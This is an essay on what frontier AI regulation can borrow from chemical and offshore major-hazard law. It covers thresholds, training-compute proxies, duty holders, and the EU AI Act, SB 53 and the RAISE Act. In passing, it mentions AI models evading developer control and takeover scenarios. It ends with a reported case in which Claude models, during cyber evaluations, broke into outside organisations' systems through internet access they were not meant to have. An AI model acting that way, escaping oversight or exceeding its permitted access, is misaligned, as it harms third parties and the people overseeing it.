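# What AI governance can borrow from major-hazard regulation, and where the borrowing fails

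## How major-hazard regulation works and where AI rules stand

Major-hazard regulation covers chemical plants, oil platforms and other installations where a sudden, uncontrolled event, such as a fire, explosion or toxic release, could seriously endanger many people or the environment. These major accidents are rare, so regulators cannot wait for a record of harm before acting. Instead, the company has to show in advance that it has the hazard under control. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to write rules for severe accidents involving advanced AI. People drafting or judging these rules can borrow from decades of industrial practice, but they have to work out which parts still work when the hazard is software.

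### One chlorine site, from notification to accident report

The main European law on major hazards is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III. Great Britain put it into national law through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), or COMAH, and kept them after leaving the EU. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, explains companies' duties under COMAH in *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*.

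A hypothetical site in England that keeps 30 tonnes of chlorine would be "upper-tier" and carry the full set of duties, because the directive's list of *Named dangerous substances* (2020) sets chlorine's lower threshold at 10 tonnes and its upper one at 25. These duties fall on the operator, the person in control of the site. The overarching duty is to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. The operator must also demonstrate to the authority that it has done so, which puts the burden of proof on the company. HSE interprets "all measures necessary" in proportion to the hazard. For risks to people, it applies the standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires a company to keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

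The operator first sends the authority a notification before construction starts, and updates it before operation. The notification identifies the operator and the person in charge, lists the substances with their quantity and physical form, and describes the activity on the site and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator must also tell the authority in advance about any significant change to these details, including closure.

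The operator then prepares a major accident prevention policy, a written statement of the company's aims and management's responsibilities. HSE expects it to be short and simple in most cases. The detail is in the safety management system that puts the policy into effect. This system covers staffing, hazard identification, operating controls, management of change (the procedure for assessing a modification before anyone makes it), emergency planning and audit. The operator reviews the policy at least every five years.

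Our chlorine works must also produce a safety report, which lower-tier sites do not need. The report describes the site, its processes and the possible accidents, and shows that the operator has taken the measures needed against them. Under the COMAH regulations, the operator must receive the authority's conclusions on the report before starting construction, before starting operation, and before making a modification that changes the inventory of dangerous substances. The operator must review the report every five years, and sooner after a major accident, before a significant modification, or when new knowledge, including from near misses, justifies it.

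Inspectors then check whether the plant matches its documents. Under the European Union's directive, site visits must be no more than one year apart for upper-tier sites and three years apart for lower-tier ones, unless the authority has its own programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. The authority must send the operator its conclusions within four months of a visit and return within six months if it found an important breach. It must prohibit operation if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient.

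In practice, the directive is applied less strictly than it is written. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022. At the end of 2022, 11,059 establishments fell under the directive, about 43% of them upper-tier. Inspectors visited 65% of the upper-tier sites at least once a year, and the rest were on appraisal-based programmes. Authorities do close sites, but seldom. Nine member states used the power to prohibit, against 67 establishments, or 0.6% of the total.

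There are two emergency plans. The operator writes an internal plan for action on the site, after consulting its workers and the emergency services. The local authority writes an external plan for the surrounding area, using information the operator must supply. Each must review and test its plan at least every three years, but the European Commission found that 21% of existing external plans in 2022 had not been tested in more than three years. Member states mostly attributed this to the pandemic.

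The public has a right to information about a site even if no accident has happened there. Anyone can look up the site's name, its activity, its hazardous substances and the date of its last inspection. People who could be affected by an accident at the chlorine works must receive instructions on what to do if one happens, without having to ask for them. Under the directive they can also ask for the safety report, though the operator can have confidential parts left out.

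After a serious chlorine release, the European Union's directive requires the operator to report, as soon as practicable, the circumstances, the substances involved, the emergency measures taken and the steps planned to prevent a recurrence. The authority must then collect the information needed for a full analysis of the technical, organisational and managerial aspects of the accident. The member state must also send the findings to the Commission within a year, for a database that authorities across the Union can use.

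That database held 87 published events for 2019 to 2022, of which 62 counted as major accidents and 24 as near misses. The European Commission takes the figures as evidence that the directive significantly helps to keep accidents rare. That seems partly plausible to me, but the figures alone give it little support, because they include no comparison with similar sites outside the law and reports can reach the database up to two years late. The Commission's headline figure of 22 major accidents a year also matches the average for all 87 events, whereas the 62 major accidents average about 15 or 16 a year.

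### Goal-setting and prescriptive law

The chlorine works has a good deal of freedom in how it meets its duties, and UK offshore law gives operators more. It is the usual model of goal-setting regulation, in which the law sets the required result and the duty holder (the person or company legally responsible for controlling the hazard) chooses how to achieve it. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the operator of a production platform must write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is safe enough in its stated context. The operator must send the case to the authority at least six months before it begins operating, and may not operate until the authority accepts it. This is stricter than the onshore rule, which requires the operator to wait for the authority's conclusions but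 not for its acceptance. The offshore operator must also appoint an independent verifier to examine the safety-critical parts of the platform, including computer programs, and must keep a note of any reservation the verifier expresses about the verification scheme.

The American approach to chemical plants is more prescriptive, in that a company complies by carrying out activities listed in the law. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires an employer to compile written information on the process and then analyse its hazards with a recognised method, such as a "what-if" study or a fault tree. A team must repeat the analysis every five years. The employer must also certify its operating procedures every year and retrain operators at least every three. The employer performs a safety review before starting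 up a new plant, but does not need the agency's acceptance to start. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management*, Congress specified the minimum elements of the standard in 1990.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, criticized this design after investigating a 2010 explosion at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. It concluded that the federal rules, though intended to be performance-based, appeared to work mainly as reactive lists of activities. Changing the rules took extensive rulemaking, so they fell behind good practice, and none required the refineries to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) or anything similar. *ALARP is needed*, a trade-press account in ISHN, reports that only two of the federal standard's 14 elements, hazard analysis and mechanical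 integrity, set goals. CSB's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013) announced a draft report that urged California to adopt a safety case regime for its refineries.

The complaint about stagnation matters a great deal for AI, because a list of required tests could be out of date within a year of enactment. Goal-setting law copes better with new technology, but it does not cover new activities automatically. HSE's *Public consultation response* records that HSE had to consult on amendments before it could apply existing safety regulations to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production. Goal-setting also depends on a regulator whose staff can tell a good argument from a bad one. Without them, a government that copied the safety case would get little more than paperwork. Such staff are expensive, and British operators pay for them. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory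 Outlook*, a law firm's bulletin, reports that HSE's hourly charge rose in April 2026 to £218 for COMAH work and £332 for offshore safety.

### How a company makes and uses a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. To train one, a developer runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text and other data well. Further training rewards the model for useful answers and completed tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in FLOP, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

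The finished model's abilities are harder to predict. Developers assess them through evaluations, in which their own staff and sometimes outsiders test, for instance, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If the model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to get the model to show it.

Developers often use a model internally well before any customer has access. Their engineers give it coding and research work, sometimes as an agent that carries out long tasks with access to the company's own systems. A chemical plant has a recognisable day when the dangerous substance arrives and the process starts, but some of a model's danger may already be present during training or internal use. A law that applies only from public release may therefore take effect after the danger has begun.

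Developers usually release a model through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights on servers they control. They can then monitor for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or modify the model, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

Developers publish two kinds of document alongside this cycle. A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards. A system card describes one model, along with the tests the developer ran on it and the safeguards it applied. The framework resembles the chlorine works' prevention policy, and the card includes some of the same information as a safety report.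 But developers commonly publish the card on the day they release the model, after they have made the release decision it might have informed.

### The AI laws as of October 2026

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to show compliance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, but its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with the companies.

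The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act borrow more of major-hazard regulation's documentation requirements than of its review before operation. All three let a developer release a model without waiting for a regulator's conclusions, whereas the operator of even a modest upper-tier chemical site must wait for them before starting operations.

### Three differences between a chemical site and a frontier model

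Whether AI law should add such a gate, and what a regulator would examine at it, depends on how similar the two hazards are. The first difference is that there is no physical model of the hazard from AI. The European Union's Seveso directive has a procedure for proposing to exclude a substance that cannot in practice cause a major accident. The assessment uses measurable properties such as physical form, vapour pressure and concentration, from which an engineer can calculate the size of a toxic cloud. Nobody can make a comparable calculation of the harm an AI model might do from its weights or training compute. The gap is narrower in one respect, because a Seveso safety report may describe the conditions under which an accident could happen instead of its probability, but that description still relies on known chemistry.

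A frontier model is also a general-purpose product that changes quickly. The chlorine works notifies the authority of its activity, which stays much the same for years, so a five-year review makes sense. A model's developer cannot list what millions of users will ask of the model. The developer may replace the model within months, and in the meantime can alter its safeguards or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes may affect what the model can do.

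Finally, the harm from AI is not tied to one place. Seveso duties attach to an "establishment", the whole location under an operator's control, and the directive excludes the transport of dangerous substances by road, rail or pipeline outside it. Inspectors therefore know which site to visit, and the local authority knows which households need safety information. An AI model can run in data centres in several countries and contribute to an attack in another by a user the developer doesn't know. Once the model's weights are public, there may be no operator in control of the hazard.

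## Defining the accident and setting the entry threshold

A major-hazard law for AI needs to define the harms it is meant to prevent and set a measurable threshold for which companies it covers. Chemical law does these separately. The definition of a major accident establishes what an operator must prevent, while the tonnes of dangerous substances on the site determine whether the operator has any duties.

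### What counts as an accident

The EU's Seveso III directive defines a major accident as an occurrence, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments at a site the directive covers. It must involve at least one dangerous substance and lead to serious danger to human health or the environment. The danger may be "immediate or delayed", and inside or outside the site. The definition requires danger rather than harm, so an accident can qualify even if it hurts nobody.

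IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022), an environmental policy institute's account of the law, calls the very similar wording of the previous directive "not precise". The imprecision does little damage in practice, because whether an operator has duties does not depend on that wording. A site with 30 tonnes of chlorine is upper-tier however "serious danger" is interpreted. The EU's criteria for reporting an accident do use numbers, starting at a single death.

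California's definition is much tighter. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

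- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The first number counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so the threshold is considerably lower than the 50 deaths given in some summaries of the law, including Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The figure was a political choice; in a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft, it was more than 100 people.

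The closed list leaves gaps. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack does not seem to fit any of the three kinds, however many patients die, because there is human oversight of a sort. "Single incident" is also harder to apply than at a chemical site, where an accident has a place and a time. Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each over six months. The losses total $2 billion, but SB 53 does not define an incident, so the developer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident.

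The EU, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" very broadly. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, it is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. The definition requires no event and sets no minimum harm, so it could include almost anything serious, and a developer cannot tell from it how bad an outcome has to be.

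For a regime modelled on major-hazard law, the best definition probably lies between the American and European ones. It would require an event and set a minimum severity, as SB 53 does, but would list kinds of event only as examples, as Seveso does with "such as", to leave room for accidents nobody has thought of.

### Harms that no single event contains

Many of the harms people fear from AI would never show up in a count of incidents. Employers could replace workers a few at a time until whole occupations are gone. Chatbots could slightly shift the political opinions of millions of users without any conversation that someone would call an attack. A lender's model could turn down applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, though each refusal would look ordinary.

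Some researchers think that slow harms of this kind could end as badly as a sudden catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any takeover. They reason that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation, and that this dependence will shrink as AI does more.

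Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want risk thresholds to cover cumulative harms as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Their first draft, from November 2024, dealt with malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, they added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They argue that the most probable harms will come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains, and that focusing narrowly on catastrophic misuse lets industry escape responsibility for these harms. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also starts from rights rather than catastrophes. Its September 2026 report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, calls for a single AI bill with duties graded by risk and prior approval of some systems that pose a high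 risk to human rights.

Lawmakers regulating industry faced a similar choice and used different laws for different harms. A chemical plant can harm people through an explosion, through decades of low-level emissions, and through the solvent its employees breathe on every shift. Only the explosion comes under major-accident law. Environmental permits limit the emissions, workplace exposure limits protect the employees, and chemicals law restricts the sale and use of the most harmful substances. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001), which proposed amendments to the previous Seveso directive after several accidents, follows this division for metal mining by leaving "everyday pollution" to guidance under the law on pollution permits.

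The treatment of carcinogens shows how the directive separates major accidents from other harms. Cancer usually follows long exposure, so the working group that reviewed the directive's list paid particular attention to potent carcinogens and to those that might cause cancer after a single exposure. The Commission then withdrew acrylamide from the proposed additions, partly because damage to the nervous system would be the main concern in an accident and the directive already covered acrylamide as a toxic substance. How the exposure happens mattered more than how bad the disease is. A ten-minute release that causes cancers twenty years later can be a major accident, since the definition includes delayed danger. By the same test, a major-accident regime for AI should cover the theft of a model's weights that leads to a biological attack two years later, but not a slow fall in the demand for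 human labour.

This division seems right for AI too, mainly because the tools of major-hazard law would not work on slow harms. A safety case is an argument that particular sequences of events will not end in disaster, and an investigator needs an event to investigate. No developer could write a credible safety case ruling out the gradual loss of human influence, because that outcome also depends on what every other developer, employer and government does. Adding that harm to the definition would lengthen every safety case and change very little.

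But the industrial division works only if other laws cover the rest, as mining showed. The original Seveso directive left out mining and some waste disposal, and the Commission later defended keeping both exclusions, arguing that these activities "do not fall easily within the framework". In 1998 a dam holding mine waste burst in Spain and poisoned part of the Coto Doñana national park. In January 2000 a similar dam burst at Baia Mare in Romania and released cyanide into the Tisza river.

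Existing law already covers some of AI's slow harms. Many countries' discrimination laws apply to a lender whether or not it uses a model. Employment law and unemployment insurance soften job losses, though nobody designed them for the losses that mass automation might bring. Much less law covers persuasion by chatbots, and almost none covers the gradual loss of human influence. Raman and colleagues' complaint about accountability is strongest there. A legislature that passes a narrow accident law should therefore state which harms it leaves out and who is responsible for them, or the public will assume that the law covers AI risk as a whole.

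Regulators enforcing the different laws could at least share evidence. Under Seveso III, authorities must accept equivalent information that an operator has already submitted under other EU laws. Similarly, a developer could submit the same tests of its model's persuasiveness to both an accident regulator and an election authority.

### Tonnes, tiers and the addition rule

Seveso's entry test is a list that gives a lower-tier and an upper-tier threshold for each substance. Part of the list sets these thresholds by hazard category, so any substance in the most acutely toxic category has thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes. The rest sets thresholds for individually named substances, and these override the category thresholds.

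| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

A site holding 750 kilograms of phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War, falls in the same tier as one holding 25,000 tonnes of petrol. The tier depends on the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so a company cannot lower its tier by running down its tanks before an inspection. The quantity also includes substances that could foreseeably form if the operator lost control of the process.

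Many sites hold several dangerous substances, each below its threshold. For them the directive has an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results, and the site is in that tier if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

where q is the quantity on the site and Q the threshold for the same substance. Take a site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia. Against the upper thresholds, chlorine gives 15/25 = 0.6 and ammonia gives 100/200 = 0.5. The total is 1.1, so the site is upper-tier, although neither substance alone would make it so. The operator does the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, which avoids adding a gas that is only poisonous to a liquid that is only flammable.

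This operator can easily drop to the lower tier by cutting its chlorine by three tonnes, to 12, which brings the total to 0.98. The cut also makes the site safer, because less chlorine can escape. A threshold is more valuable when the obvious way to get under it reduces the danger.

The property comes from physics. Twice as much chlorine can make a release twice as large. With explosives, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with roughly the cube root of the mass, so eight times the mass produces that pressure about twice as far away. These relationships do not change, so the thresholds can stay the same. Chlorine's thresholds in the *Named Substances* list of the UK's 1999 regulations were the same as they are now.

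The quantities involve more judgement than the table suggests. The group that reviewed carcinogens thought that setting thresholds by equal harm would put them near the 5 and 20 tonnes used for very toxic substances, but it proposed 0.5 and 2 tonnes because of public concern and gaps in the data. The existing threshold of one kilogram had unintentionally brought hospitals and research institutes under the rules. For petroleum products, another group proposed an upper threshold of 5,000 tonnes, and the European Commission raised it to 25,000 after objections that the lower figure would overburden industry and the authorities.

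The wrong measure can also miss a dangerous site. On 13 May 2000, explosions at S.E. Fireworks in Enschede, the Netherlands, killed 22 people and injured almost 1,000. The company had a licence for a large amount of fireworks, but on one reading of the Seveso rules its site fell outside them. The rules sorted explosives by how easily they ignite rather than by whether they would all go off at once. They also didn't make clear how a firework's gross weight related to the quantity of explosive in it. The EU did not adopt a directive amending the rules until 2003.

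### Training compute in place of tonnes

AI law uses training compute as a threshold, much as Seveso uses tonnes of a dangerous substance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, from the European Commission's online edition of the law as it stood in July 2026, sets the EU threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

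SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and adds a revenue test. Any developer that trains a model above that threshold must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the main decisions California has to make in implementing the law.

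The revenue test creates two tiers, but unlike Seveso's, they do not reflect levels of hazard. Under Seveso, a small company with 30 tonnes of chlorine is upper-tier. In California, a start-up with little revenue and a model trained with 10^26 operations has the lighter duties, even if its model is as dangerous as a large competitor's and its safety team is much smaller. The legislature reasonably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company that can pay for a training run of this size can presumably pay for a safety framework too.

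The case for using compute is that more of it has usually produced a more capable model. But no equivalent of the cube-root rule for explosions underlies this correlation, which shifts as developers change their methods. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which gives the reasoning behind the EU threshold, presents compute as one of several approximations of capability and adds that the threshold should change with the technology.

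The most obvious reason is that algorithms keep improving, so developers can get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h years, it falls to a tenth after h × log2(10), or about 3.3h years. With a halving time of one year, chosen only for illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. A developer could then reach it with far less compute than California's threshold.

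Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains part of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The EU's count includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, so it partly accounts for distillation. SB 53's count covers the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data. Neither text clearly includes the compute used to train the large model.

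A model can also do better if it uses more computing when it runs, for instance by reasoning at length or trying many solutions to the same problem. Two users of the same model could therefore have quite different abilities available to them, depending on how much computing they pay for. Neither law counts the computing used at this stage.

A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. This is an estimate, since OpenAI does not publish the figures, and one pair of models does not show that compute and capability are no longer generally correlated. But if the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and exempted the stronger one. A threshold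 on the quantity of chlorine does not have this problem, because a larger quantity of chlorine is more hazardous.

A compute threshold also creates a worse incentive than a chemical one. An operator who cuts the chlorine on site to 12 tonnes makes the site safer, but a developer who uses better algorithms or distillation to stay under 10^26 operations gets a model that is cheaper to train and may be just as dangerous.

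The AI laws also lack a proper addition rule. Both add up compute over the history of a single model, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages, but they don't add it up across models. A company could therefore combine several models into a system more capable than any of them while each model stays below the threshold.

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still defend them, because a developer can estimate compute before there is a model to test. Under SB 53, a company can therefore become a frontier developer by starting a training run for which it intends to use enough compute, much as Seveso counts the anticipated presence of a substance. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter for models that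 need closer scrutiny. They would make capability the main trigger for extra safety measures. They regard thresholds based on risk itself as ideal in theory, but consider today's risk estimates too unreliable to depend on.

The filter argument is a good one if developers of harmless models can leave the regime quickly, because catching too many models then does little harm. Missing a dangerous model does much more damage than catching a harmless one, and compute thresholds will miss more dangerous models as efficiency improves. A law that uses compute as a filter therefore needs another way to bring models under regulation.

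### Capability, company and revision

Under the EU's AI Act, a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk however much compute was used to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII start with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute, and Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Similarly, under the Seveso Directive, a substance that chemicals law has not classified goes provisionally into the closest category if it has equivalent potential for a major accident.

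California has no equivalent in its definition of a frontier model. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left the problem to future legislation.

One problem with capability triggers is that the developer usually runs the tests, and a result above the line costs it money. A low score is also less conclusive than the gauge on a chlorine tank. Outside testers would help, as would treating a model above the compute line as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. Seveso similarly keeps a substance on its list until somebody makes the case for removing it.

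A more basic flaw is that the EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Recital 111, they are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the definition while remaining just as able to help. Major-hazard rules don't stop covering chlorine at one plant because a larger plant has opened elsewhere. California's definitions have the same weakness, because their yearly review aims to keep the law focused on the frontier. A major-hazard law for AI needs a fixed level of dangerous capability as its main trigger. It could also use a relative trigger to catch capabilities that nobody has thought to test for.

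The question of what the threshold should track also affects the dispute over the EU's figure of 10^25. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The July 2026 text still set the threshold at 10^25.

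The 10^25 FLOP threshold is clearly too low by now if the aim is to regulate only the frontier, but if the aim is to catch dangerous models, efficiency gains are a reason to keep it there or even lower it. Raising it would reduce the regulator's workload but let more efficient models through. It seems better to make the presumption quick and cheap to rebut, which would ease the burden on developers of harmless models without raising the threshold.

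Any trigger needs updating over time. The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are sensible criteria for any trigger. The EU's experience suggests that the power to revise a threshold is not enough, so a law could make the threshold expire unless the regulator confirms or changes it each year and publishes its reasons.

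Another option is to attach the duties to the company instead of the model. A law could cover any developer whose annual spending on AI research, or total compute across all its models, exceeds a set amount. This would restore something like the addition rule, and it would cover models that a company distils from larger ones or uses only internally. Seveso similarly attaches duties to a whole establishment. But such a law would miss a small group that obtains a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by modifying one whose weights someone else has published.

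A workable regime could use all three measures for different purposes. Company size would determine who needs a safety management system, a fixed level of dangerous capability would determine which models need a full safety case, and training compute would give the regulator early notice of large training runs. This would require far more individual judgement than checking tonnages against a list. Seveso authorities could hardly make such judgements for thousands of sites, but an AI regulator supervising fewer than a dozen large developers probably could.

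## Deciding who carries the duty when there is no site

An entry threshold determines whether the law applies, but the law must also name who has to control the hazard. In industry, this is usually the single company that runs the plant, because it knows the plant best and can normally afford the safeguards. An AI system may have no such company. One company may train the model, another may adapt it, and a third may connect it to its own customer records, possibly all in different countries.

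### Operators, licensees and suppliers

Seveso III places its duties on the operator in control of the site. National law can also treat someone as the operator if the owner has delegated to them decisive economic or technical power over the plant. For offshore production platforms, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* make the operator the duty holder. For other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs, the duty holder is the owner, defined as whoever controls the installation's operation or is entitled to control it.

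Offshore law also places duties on the licensee, the company that holds the government's permission to extract the oil. A licensee that appoints another firm as operator must ensure that the firm can do the job and take all reasonable steps to see that the operator carries out its duties. Under the EU's 2013 offshore safety directive, the licensee is also financially liable for environmental damage from the operations, even if the operator caused it.

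Some British duties don't depend on controlling an installation. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their workforce to health and safety risks. Section 6 covers companies that design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. They must ensure these articles are safe as far as reasonably practicable, arrange the necessary tests and tell customers how to use the articles safely. A supplier can shed part of this duty if the customer promises in writing to take specified precautions.

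HSE bases its approach on the idea that whoever creates a risk is in the best position to control it, and it already applies the 1974 Act to AI in workplaces. Sections 3 and 6 of the Act suit AI better than Seveso's definition of an operator because neither requires a site. But they protect only health and safety, so they would probably not cover the theft of a database, and a model's weights may well not count as an "article" under section 6.

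### Hazards that move or lie abroad

Industrial law has already had to deal with hazards outside a regulator's territory. The EU's 2013 offshore directive, adopted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, covers companies registered in the EU that drill elsewhere, directly or through subsidiaries. If their home government asks, these companies must report the circumstances of any major accident they were involved in. The UK offshore regulations also require a company's major accident prevention policy to cover its installations outside the EU. Both rules make the company answerable at home for its conduct abroad, although neither lets a European inspector board a rig off Brazil.

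Pipelines and transport have their own rules. A pipeline still has an operator, but nobody controls the whole journey of a chlorine tanker, so the European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road divides the duties. The consignor must classify the goods correctly, the company filling the tank must check that it is in good condition, and the carrier must check the vehicle and its documents. Giving each company responsibility for what it is in a position to check is probably a better model for AI than the single operator of a chemical site.

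### Candidates along the AI supply chain

At least six kinds of organisation could carry a duty for an AI model. The table compares them by how much control they have over the hazard, how much they know about it and whether they could pay for safeguards or compensation.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Ability to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Full before release, and afterwards if it hosts the model | The best available, though incomplete | High at the largest companies |
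| Cloud host | Can cut off the computing | Little about what the model is doing | Usually high |
| Company that fine-tunes | Over its own changes | Good on the changes, poor on the original | Varies |
| Deployer | Over tools, data and permissions | Good on the use, poor on the model | Varies |
| Outside evaluator | Over the test environment, if it runs one | Good on the abilities it tests | Usually low |
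| Publisher of open weights | Full before release, almost none after | That of a developer, if it trained the model | Varies widely |

The developer is the best candidate overall and should carry the main duty for any model it hosts. Greg Sadler, lead author of an Australian report on AI risks, argues in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (Journal of Cyber Policy) that regulation should assign each risk to whoever can best manage it. He adds that Australian businesses can do little about risks inside a "black box" that someone else built.

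Deployers still control a good deal. A bank decides whether its AI agent can only draft payments or also send them, and the model's developer may never learn which it chose. Assigning the duty gets harder when one company's agent deals with another's. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute that found these interactions create risks no single organisation can fully see or control. The study distinguishes agents under one organisation's governance from those under shared governance and those meeting in open environments. A duty on each deployer would work reasonably well where one organisation governs all the agents, but poorly in open environments, where a deployer may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

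A cloud host can stop a customer's model without understanding it, so it could have a narrow duty to know who is renting large amounts of computing power and to cut them off when a regulator orders it to. It would be unreasonable to expect the host to judge whether a customer's model is safe, and the host would have to inspect confidential work to do so.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. Provider is the AI Act's term for the company with a developer's duties. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

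This sets a very high bar. To meet it, a company that fine-tunes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the amount at which the EU presumes a model trained from scratch has systemic risk. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule sensibly exempts thousands of small firms that adapt a model to legal or medical vocabulary, but it also exempts the modifier most likely to make the model dangerous. A better rule would keep the compute test and also cover anyone who knowingly removes a safeguard or trains the model for a dangerous ability.

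### The laboratories and their evaluation contractor

In 2026 a series of accidents tested the division of duties between developer and evaluator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The tests used environments from Irregular, an Israeli start-up that assesses models for the large AI companies. Each model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed.

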